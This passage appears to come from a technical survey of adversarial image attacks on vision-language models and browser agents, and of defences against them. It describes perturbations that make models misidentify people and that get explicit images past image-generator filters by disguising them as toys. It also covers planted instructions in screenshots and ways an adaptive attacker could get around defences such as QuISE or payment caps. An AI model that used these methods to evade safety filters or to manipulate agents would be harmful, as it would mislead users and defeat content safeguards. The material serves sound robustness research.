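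Zhang and colleagues approximated the hypothetical attacker by running ordinary projected gradient descent on several public CLIP encoders, usually with 15,000 steps and an ε of 8/255. They tested six commercial or openly available models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Some experiments used related models that generate images.

The identity manipulation test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. Grok 4.2 named the person the picture was altered to resemble in 54.4% of cases, Qwen in 48.9%, Llama in 35.6% and Gemini in 22.2%. All four failed to name the person actually photographed much more often, in 84% to 96% of cases. The test did not include GPT-5.4 and Claude, which refuse to identify people in pictures.

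The filter-evasion test used ten explicit images altered to resemble dolls or teddy bears. Three image generators had refused to make cartoon versions of any of the originals, but they accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered images, depending on the generator and the toy. In a related test, a Google image generator refused every request to show certain public figures smoking a cigar by a pool, but accepted 86% after the photographs were altered to resemble computer-generated faces.

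The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% combines results from these tests. The 22% is how often Gemini named the chosen celebrity, and the 100% is how often Grok's image generator accepted pictures that resembled dolls. These are different tasks, so the range doesn't show how well the two models resist the same attack.

### Did anyone look at the pictures?

The identity results measure only the behavioural goal. Zhang and colleagues report no test with viewers, so we don't know how often the observer constraint also held. They acknowledge that the changes are not fully imperceptible, and that at 8/255 some are barely noticeable while others are more apparent. High-resolution pictures can show traces of the target. In one comparison, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT described an original and its altered version as showing different people. When asked which picture had been manipulated, all three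 picked the right one because of its visible noise.

Let $b$ be the share of attempts that reach the behavioural goal and $o$ the share in which the observer suspects nothing. The share $s$ in which both happen can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\; b + o - 1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(b,\, o)$$

With Grok's 54.4% and a hypothetical 70% for unsuspecting viewers, $s$ could be anywhere from 24.4% to 54.4%. It would be near the lower end if the pictures that fooled the model best also looked the strangest, which is plausible because stronger changes help the attack.

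A smaller budget would make the changes harder to see, but success depends heavily on ε. In the identity tests, the models almost never named the intended person at 4/255, and all of them did so considerably more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. FRA-Attack shows a similar steep drop below 8/255. Pictures with prominent writing, such as the medicine boxes, needed 32/255, probably because the models read the text on them. Easier goals may need less. A 4/255 change to a photograph of an Apple Watch made most of the models recommend a rival's watch instead.

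The model's reply can also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, brandless shoes because of their "Air Jordan styling", which a user looking at the shoes might find odd. It also answered a question about a common painkiller with a warning, then explained at length that the medicine was Roaccutane. Zhang and colleagues removed that explanation by asking for a one-sentence answer, but an attacker who only posts the picture can't control how the user words the question.

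The filter tests had a different observer constraint, and the researchers did check it. The attacker wanted the cartoon to keep the explicit content, and they confirmed by hand that it did. In a random 15% sample of the cigar pictures, most showed the public figure exactly and the rest showed a resemblance. These results come closer to measuring complete success than the identity results do.

The study weakens the 2018 critique but does not overturn it. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for a case in which the attacker must make indistinguishable changes to an input they did not choose. Here the attacker chooses the picture, and most users never see the original, so they can't compare the two. The medicine photograph only has to look real, which makes it a non-suspicious input. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a false claim can spread even if some users notice something. But a sticker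 or a written instruction would often ruin this attack, and a small perturbation is a sensible way to avoid that. The study shows that the attack is possible on real services but does not report that anyone has used it for harm.

### Four situations

When an honest user sees the image, as with the medicine, the norm-bounded threat model is a reasonable first approximation. Bailey and colleagues similarly justify a small ε by noting that an attacker may need to trick a person into passing the image on to a model. The share of users who become suspicious is still what matters, and ε is only a proxy for it. A conspicuous edit usually fails here, but a false claim printed on a product's packaging can succeed because shoppers are used to seeing text there.

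If the attacker is the user, the changes to the image don't have to be hidden from the user. Bailey and colleagues therefore consider unlimited changes the most relevant case for images that override a model's safety training. Rando and colleagues explain why a norm limit has little meaning for such attacks. For a classifier, the limit is meant to keep the original label correct. But a model that must never give certain dangerous instructions must withhold them whatever the image shows, so there is no original answer to preserve, and even a conspicuous edit succeeds if the model complies.

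The attacker may still have to preserve something else. In the filter tests, the image generator has to reproduce the forbidden content, so the attacker can't hide that content under a sticker. Zhang and colleagues count the generator as one of the observers. Their limit of 8/255 was stricter than necessary, because the attacker would have tolerated visible noise as long as the cartoon came out as intended. Such an attacker may therefore be able to achieve higher success rates than those reported.

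When nobody is watching an agent, the attacker is also free to make visible changes, but usually in a smaller space. For example, the owner of an advertisement on a web page controls one rectangle of the agent's screenshot. Bailey and colleagues' fixed patches represent this situation. Visible manipulation describes it better than a perturbation budget does, and a large fake button succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task before anyone looks.

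"Nobody watching" should also mean that no software is checking the content. A filter that reads text in advertisements may reject a written instruction but let a pattern of noise through. A person would understand the instruction more easily than the noise, and might overlook the noise more easily. The attacker has to know what the filter checks to choose between the two.

A task can move into the first situation if a person checks the result. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, a page of search results for smart watches in which one picture showed a toy watch made of candy. They altered the picture so that the agent would take it for an Apple Watch, and the agent recommended it as "more premium". A user who looks at the recommendation before paying will probably see the candy. If the agent pays by itself, the user finds out when the order arrives.

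Passers-by and auditors may look after the model has acted, so the threat model has to account for time. Zhang and colleagues describe the constraint on sellers who manipulate product pictures as plausible deniability, meaning that an auditor should take the picture for a routine submission. Faint noise might pass for poor compression. A written instruction in the picture to choose this product can work just as well on shopping agents, but it identifies the seller as the culprit. A conspicuous edit can therefore succeed when the product is sold and still fail a later audit.

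An auditor who holds the original file comes closest to the observer assumed by the strict rule of indistinguishability, because the auditor can compare the two versions. This auditor would detect the altered pictures, since subtracting one file from the other reveals even a change of a single level.

Someone who sees the input later can make an attack pointless, even if nobody suspects an attack. For example, a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets might alter a number plate so that the software misreads it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this would do little more than send the photograph to a human reviewer, who could read the plate. A spray that overexposes the photograph would work better, because it defeats both the software and the reviewer.

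On the street, an attacker only needs passers-by to leave the edit alone, as with the graffiti-like stickers on the stop sign. The threat model that fits is visible manipulation with two further limits that can't be checked from the pixels: people must not recognise the edit as an attack, and it must stay up long enough to work.

### Two attempts, scored under each rule

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph by up to 16/255, and a chatbot describes it as the attacker intended, but most viewers notice a strange texture. Another attacker puts a sticker on a road sign. The sticker misleads passing delivery robots, but people can still read the sign, and a cleaner removes the sticker within a day.

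| Rule | Photograph at 16/255 | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 8/255 | Fails | Fails |
| Budget of 16/255 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Indistinguishable | Fails | Fails |
| Content-preserving | Succeeds if the subject is still clear | Succeeds |
| Non-suspicious | Fails if viewers suspect tampering | Succeeds if people take it for graffiti |
| Content-constrained | Succeeds if it carries the required content | Succeeds if it carries the required content |
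| Unconstrained | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Behavioural goal and observer constraint | Fails with each user who becomes suspicious | Succeeds until an observer recognises the attack |
| Must still work after a week | Succeeds if it stays online and still convinces users | Fails |

The photograph counts as a failure under a budget of 8/255 and as a success under 16/255, although viewers see the same texture in both cases. Whether the texture matters depends on how they interpret it. Some may blame a bad camera and still believe the chatbot. A test with viewers should therefore measure whether they would trust the answer, as well as whether they noticed a change.

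The sticker exceeds both budgets because it replaces pixels outright. Its removal matters only if the attacker needs the sticker to last. An attacker who wants one particular robot to take a wrong turn succeeds within minutes, before a cleaner removes the sticker.

For an attacker who wants to disrupt as many robots as possible, how long a sticker stays up matters as much as its success rate. In a hypothetical case where 500 robots pass each day, a conspicuous sticker that misleads 80% of them causes 400 errors if a cleaner removes it after one day. A fainter sticker that misleads only 5% but stays up for 30 days causes 750. The fainter sticker does more damage over the month, even though the conspicuous one is sixteen times as likely to mislead each robot that passes it.

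## What a defence against each kind of attack proves

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked undefended CLIP models with a budget of 8/255. One of them, a ViT-B/16, labelled 66.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and still managed 62.6% to 64.6% under transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the noise on a different model. Its accuracy fell to about 43% when the attacker could query it, and to zero when the attacker had its weights and searched in several steps. An evaluator who tried only the transfer attacks would have concluded that this model hardly needed a defence.

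Researchers should therefore test a defence against an adaptive attack, or prove that it works against every change the rules allow. They have applied both standards to defences against small perturbations. For attacks that use written words, they have mostly tested defences on fixed sets of images, which is a much weaker test.

### Adversarial training

The main defence against small perturbations is to train the model on them. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst change within the budget:

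$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x)} L\big(F_{\theta}(x'),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training images, the program first attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered images. Because the perturbations are new for every batch, the model can't just memorise old ones. Seven attack steps take roughly seven times as much computation as the weight update they precede.

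Mądry and colleagues compared two versions of the same CIFAR-10 network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The defended network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences because it leaves the network with usable gradients, so white-box PGD is already a fair adaptive attack on it. A stronger search can lower the measured robustness somewhat, but that robustness doesn't depend on a rounding step or random filter that an attacker could remove.

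Training with a perturbation budget gives no assurance above that budget. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above that value. Robustness up to 0.3 also does not help against a visible edit, such as the line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across a digit to fool the same kind of network.

For CLIP, developers can apply this training to the vision encoder alone. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCoA, which attacks each training image and then trains the encoder to move the attacked image's embedding closer to the text embedding of the correct label. With a budget of 1/255, this raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

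TeCoA needs labels, and it moves the embeddings of clean images as well, which is awkward if a language model has already learned to work with the old ones. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore used the original encoder's output as the target. Their method, FARE, trains a new encoder $E$ to give every attacked image the embedding that the original encoder $E_0$ gave the clean one:

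$$\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| E(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

Clean images keep roughly their old embeddings, so developers can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pre-training and again while the full model learns to answer questions. It reports considerably more robustness from this than from fine-tuning a finished encoder.

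FARE's encoders were trained for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, but recent transfer attacks on commercial models mostly use 16/255. An encoder that resists attacks at 4/255 may also resist some of these larger ones, but those results don't show that it would.

### Certificates for small perturbations

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack exists. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The defender adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no change with an L2 length below

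$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make the smoothed classifier return another label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The idea is that a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one. The label's share of the vote can fall only by a limited amount, and the formula gives the shortest shift that could bring it down to a half.

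With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, which is very small for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If an attacker shifted all 150,528 values by the same amount, the certificate would cover a shift of only 0.4 of one 8-bit level in each value. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has a length of 1, which already exceeds the radius. Patches are far outside it, since even a fully flipped square of 7 × 7 pixels has a length of 12.1.

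More agreement among the noisy copies doesn't help much. The defender can only estimate $p$ from samples, and has to use a value that is very unlikely to be too high. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, a 99.9% confidence bound would put $p$ at about 0.99993 and the radius at about 1.9. That radius would cover one pixel turning from black to white, but not two. A larger σ increases the radius, but 0.5 is already half the range of a pixel value, and heavier noise destroys more of the information the classifier needs.

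Within its radius, the certificate holds even against adaptive attackers who know σ and the network's weights. It guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's prediction won't change within that radius, so a wrong prediction, such as labelling a clock as a taxi, can also be certified.

### Certificates for patches

An L2 certificate is of little use against a patch because the attacker can completely change every pixel in the patch. A defence can instead rely on the patch covering only part of the image. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) classify an image many times, each time from a narrow view such as a vertical band, with the rest blanked out. Each classification counts as one vote, and a patch can affect only the votes from views that include part of it.

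Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and the classifier votes on 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide, starting at every possible column and continuing at the opposite edge where necessary. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the picture if it is square, touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. In general, for a patch of width $m$ and bands of width $s$, the winning label is certain to stay the same if

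$$n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{second}} > 2\,(m + s - 1)$$

The factor of 2 is there because changing one vote can both take it from the leader and give it to a rival. If "clock" gets 165 votes on the clean picture and "taxi" gets 40, the lead of 125 exceeds 100. In the worst case the attacker turns 50 votes for "clock" into votes for "taxi", and "clock" still wins by 115 to 90.

*PatchCleanser* uses masks instead of bands. It covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the resulting predictions. The masks are arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch. It certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere in the image, and classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

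This kind of proof covers any patch that fits within the size it allows, whether the patch is a computed pattern, a photograph of a toaster or a handwritten word. Few of the visible attacks in recent research are small enough. The fixed patch that made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence covered 7% of the image. Parekh's attack on BLIP was much smaller in total but used up to seven separate squares, so a certificate for one square patch would apply only if they were close enough together to fit inside it. Even weak noise across the whole image affects every view and can change every vote.

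Both methods count votes, which is simple with a fixed list of labels. Vote counting also works for a model that answers multiple-choice questions, but two correct free-text descriptions rarely match word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) handles this by sorting replies into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certifying the class. Such a certificate could show that a reply stays harmless within the radius, as far as the sorting is reliable, but not that it stays accurate.

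The computation required is also much greater. At one second per reply, 100,000 samples for a single image would take almost 28 hours, although a defender who accepts a smaller radius can use far fewer. Narrow views are another problem for patch voting because many questions depend on the whole scene. A band 19 pixels wide is unlikely to contain all the words on a sign, or both objects in a question about which is larger.

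### Switching off the heads that carry text

Defences against typographic attacks are designed around the cause of the error rather than the size of the edit. Since a few attention heads in CLIP pass written words on to the image embedding, *Dyslexify* switches those heads off. It ranks all heads by how much of their attention goes to the part of an image that contains text. It then removes their contributions to the class token one head at a time, keeping a removal only if it improves accuracy on images with misleading words. The procedure stops before accuracy on clean images drops by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

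The paper also tests a much simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words in the picture and a filter blurs them. The table gives accuracy in percent on a typographic version of ImageNet-100, and accuracy in reading words when the model chooses from a short list:

| Encoder | Misleading word, no defence | Heads switched off | Text blurred | Reading, no defence | Reading, heads switched off |
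|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Switching off heads gained up to 22.06 points, and no encoder lost a full point on the clean version of the same dataset. On the real handwritten notes in RTA-100, the method gained 11.9 to 16.6 points. But blurring was better for every encoder and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires running the detector on each new image, though, whereas the heads need to be switched off only once.

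The clean score doesn't reflect the defence's main drawback, a loss of reading ability, because naming the object in an ImageNet picture seldom requires reading. On the reading test, the smallest encoder lost more than half of its accuracy. That loss may be acceptable in applications that require little reading, such as classifying moles. In a CLIP model adapted for photographs of skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%. The same defence would be a poor choice for a system that identifies medicine boxes.

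*Dyslexify* reports no adaptive attack and says such a test isn't feasible because typographic attacks can't be optimised by following a gradient. But such a test doesn't need gradients. Han and colleagues optimised the wording of their slowdown signs using only queries, and an attacker could similarly search over words, fonts, sizes and positions, keeping whatever still fools the defended encoder. An attacker with access to the weights could also optimise a coloured patch by gradient and place it beside the word. The paper itself mentions that someone might design inputs that draw more attention from the text-carrying heads. The 22-point gain therefore shows that the method stops many prepared attacks, but not how well it would work against someone trying to get around it.

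### Faster ways to find the heads

*Dyslexify* has to re-evaluate the model on labelled images for each candidate head. Liu and colleagues avoid this by picking random directions in each head's output space and measuring whether attention to the written part of an image pushes the head's output in those directions. They then suppress the heads with unusually high scores for their layer. Finding these heads took less than a minute for each of five encoders and used 1,280 unlabelled images.

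On RTA-100, the five encoders averaged 71.7%, compared with 67.0% for *Dyslexify* given the same small amount of data and 68.5% with the larger amount it was designed for. For ViT-L, however, the original *Dyslexify* result was better, at 71.0% against 68.9%. Even after suppression, the best-defended encoder, a ViT-H, still made the error the attack was meant to cause, choosing the written word for 14.4% of the pictures, down from 42.0%.

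A related method by Liu and colleagues uses small auxiliary networks to break down each head's output before the selection, and it averaged 70.8% on RTA-100. One variant decides image by image whether to suppress a head, and does so only if the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. For the largest encoder, this cut the loss of clean accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.4. The paper calls this variant "adaptive" because the defence adjusts to each image, but the main experiments don't test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

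Such a switch detects text rather than deception because it was calibrated on pictures without writing. A genuine road sign or price tag may therefore trigger it just as a misleading note does. An attacker could also aim for writing that is strong enough to mislead the model but too weak to reach the threshold. It is not known whether such writing exists, but an adaptive test could show this.

The gains become very small when the encoder is part of an answering model. Liu and colleagues suppressed text-carrying heads in seven such models and asked them the attacked object questions from RIO-Bench:

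| Model | No defence | Heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2 | 49.8 |

No model gained more than 1.73 points overall, although the paper's abstract reports "substantial gains". There are two likely reasons. An answering model usually receives the vectors of all the image squares, so words in the image can reach it through many more vectors than the single class token. Some of the errors also arise later, in the language model, where changing the encoder can't correct them.

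### Replacing the text

QuISE, by Lu and colleagues, treats the answering model as a black box and edits the picture instead. It works in these steps:

1. The model lists the text it can read in the image, and a separate text detector finds where each piece is.
2. The model selects the pieces that might influence its answer to the user's question.
3. The program makes two copies of the image and replaces the selected text with words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture, using different words in each copy.
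4. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, that is the final answer. If they don't, the program returns the model's answer for the original image.

The last step is meant to protect legitimate reading of text. If a user asks for the price on a label, the two copies will usually lead to different answers because each shows different nonsense in place of the price, so the program falls back on the original.

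On 8,558 attacked images, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attack caused, depending on the model, and turned 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones. A prompt telling the models to first check for suspicious text corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and turned 2.3% to 13.0% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The largest gains were on a collection of misleading words written by a model, where Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 63.7%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on handwritten notes was already high, and rose from 99.1% to 99.7%.

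The agreement check only partly protects the model's ability to read text. On two sets of questions about text in unattacked pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score with the check, compared with 40% when the defence used one edited copy and no check. Requiring three copies to agree raised the share kept to 83%, but corrected slightly fewer attacks. Two copies can still agree on a wrong answer. For example, the model may guess a typical price from the kind of shop in both copies, and the program then replaces a correct reading with that guess.

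Losing a fifth of the reading score is still much better than learning to ignore writing, as LLaVA did when Waseda and colleagues trained it only on attacked object questions. Developers of a general assistant can't accept a model that ignores writing, and they may not want the smaller loss either.

QuISE hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack, and its fallback is an obvious target. Whenever the detector misses the text or the two answers disagree, the program returns the answer that the attacker has influenced. An attacker therefore only has to make one of the earlier steps fail. Some of these steps also rely on the attacked model to judge which text matters, and the model bases that judgement on the attacker's picture. This doesn't show that QuISE is easy to defeat, but its harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% and its recovery rate were both measured against attackers who didn't know about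 it.

### Does one defence help against the other attack?

Resistance to noise and resistance to words can be separate. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Under a multi-step white-box attack with noise of 8/255, the CLIP models classified no pictures correctly, and the ordinary classifiers at most 9.3%. Writing the name of a wrong category in eight places on each picture hurt the CLIP models much more than the ordinary classifiers, with an average drop of 34.7%. Without any special defence against words, the ordinary classifiers were less affected because they had never learned to read, which gave them little protection from noise.

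Those models were undefended, so the comparison doesn't show whether a defence against one attack helps against the other. Adversarial training probably does little against a sticky note, because it trains an encoder to treat two images alike if no pixel differs by more than a few levels, and the note changes thousands of pixels by far more than that. FARE may even preserve the weakness to words, because its training target for a picture that contains writing is the original CLIP embedding, in which the writing already has too much influence.

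QuISE acts only on text that it finds. If an attacker adds noise that makes the model mistake a photograph of a clock for a taxi, there may be no text to replace, and QuISE then returns the wrong answer unchanged. The same is true of a patch without words. Switching off text-carrying heads might block a perturbation that works through them, but a white-box attacker could compute one that works through other heads. *Dyslexify*, Lu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues tested misleading words rather than norm-bounded noise in their main experiments, so these expectations still need a direct test. That test would be easy to run, because the encoders are public and PGD is a standard tool.

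Combining defences may not solve the problem either. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some kinds of data, robustness to one type of perturbation rules out robustness to another. They compared L∞ with L1, the norm that sums the absolute sizes of all changes.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels using 10,001 numbers. One is a strong clue, usually +1 for the first label and −1 for the second. The other 10,000 are weak clues that fluctuate a lot but average +0.05 for the first label and −0.05 for the second. Their sum is reliable because it averages +500 or −500 and typically fluctuates by only about 100.

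An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can lower every weak clue by 0.1, which moves their average sum from +500 to −500 and defeats a classifier that relies on them. The strong clue only falls from 1 to 0.9, so a classifier that relies on it is safe. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can defeat that second classifier by using the whole budget to turn the strong clue from +1 into −1. The same budget can change the sum of the weak clues by only 2, so the first classifier is safe from this attacker. Weighting both kinds of clue doesn't help, because each attacker can make one kind look exactly as it would for the other label.

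Tramèr and Boneh also trained real networks on several types of perturbation at once, and these networks were less robust to each type than networks trained for that type alone. The experiments covered different norms as well as small rotations and shifts, but not stickers or written words. The example still suggests a similar trade-off between patches and faint noise, because a patch can completely replace a strong local clue and faint noise can shift many weak ones. Real pictures usually contain several strong clues in different places, so a model may be able to withstand a small patch and faint noise together, though the theorem shows that this can't be assumed.

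Simple filters have a similar limitation. Added noise and JPEG compression did little against Bailey and colleagues' moving patches, and an attacker who expects such a filter can choose large shapes.

### Defences around the model

Developers can also accept that the model will sometimes be misled and limit what follows from it. Such measures differ in which attacks they address:

| Measure | Written words | Patch or noise that changes what the model sees |
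|---|---|---|
| Removing or checking text found in images | Helps if the detector finds the text | Little or no effect |
| Separating the user's instructions from screen content | Helps against instructions, not against misleading labels | Helps only if the pixels work as an instruction |
| Asking the user to confirm an action | Helps if the user sees what will really happen | Same |
| Fixed limits on what the agent may do | Limits the damage | Same |

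A text filter is meant to stop visible manipulation, and the blurring results show that it can work well on objects with misleading labels. On a web page, removing all the text would also remove the content an agent needs, so the filter has to separate hostile text from the rest. An attacker can rephrase an instruction until it passes the filter, or use pixels that the detector doesn't recognise as text but the model still responds to. Testing the filter only on ordinary attack sentences would miss both of these attacks.

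Separating instructions from content is meant to control who can give the model orders. In the weaker version, developers train the model to treat everything in a screenshot as information, never as a command. This depends on what the model has learned, so only an adaptive attack can show how reliable it is. In the stronger version, one component receives the user's request but not the screen, and sets which actions the task may involve. A second component reads the screen but can't add actions. If the user asked for a hotel booking, a planted window could not make the agent send a file, because the first component would not have included that among the allowed actions.

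The stronger version works whether the instruction is legible or hidden in noise, since it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But it doesn't protect against false information within the permitted task. An altered picture may still convince the agent that a shabby hotel is luxurious, and the user has allowed the agent to book a hotel. The same problem arose when ChatGPT took the acne medicine for a prenatal supplement, since there was no instruction to separate.

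Requiring a person to approve every payment brings back a human observer, which makes a conspicuous fake button much less useful to the attacker. But the approval request has to come from the system's own records. If the agent has mistaken a candy watch for an Apple Watch, its description will repeat the mistake, whereas the seller's original picture, the price and the recipient's name give the user a chance to notice it. People also approve requests out of habit, especially when there are many. To evaluate confirmation as a defence, researchers would have to measure how often users approve harmful actions that an attacker has tried to make look routine.

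Fixed limits on actions come closest to a certificate. If the software that runs an agent refuses any payment above £50, no picture can make the agent pay £500 in a single payment, whether or not the attacker is held to a perturbation budget. As with certificates, an adaptive attacker will look for what the rule leaves out, such as ten payments of £50.
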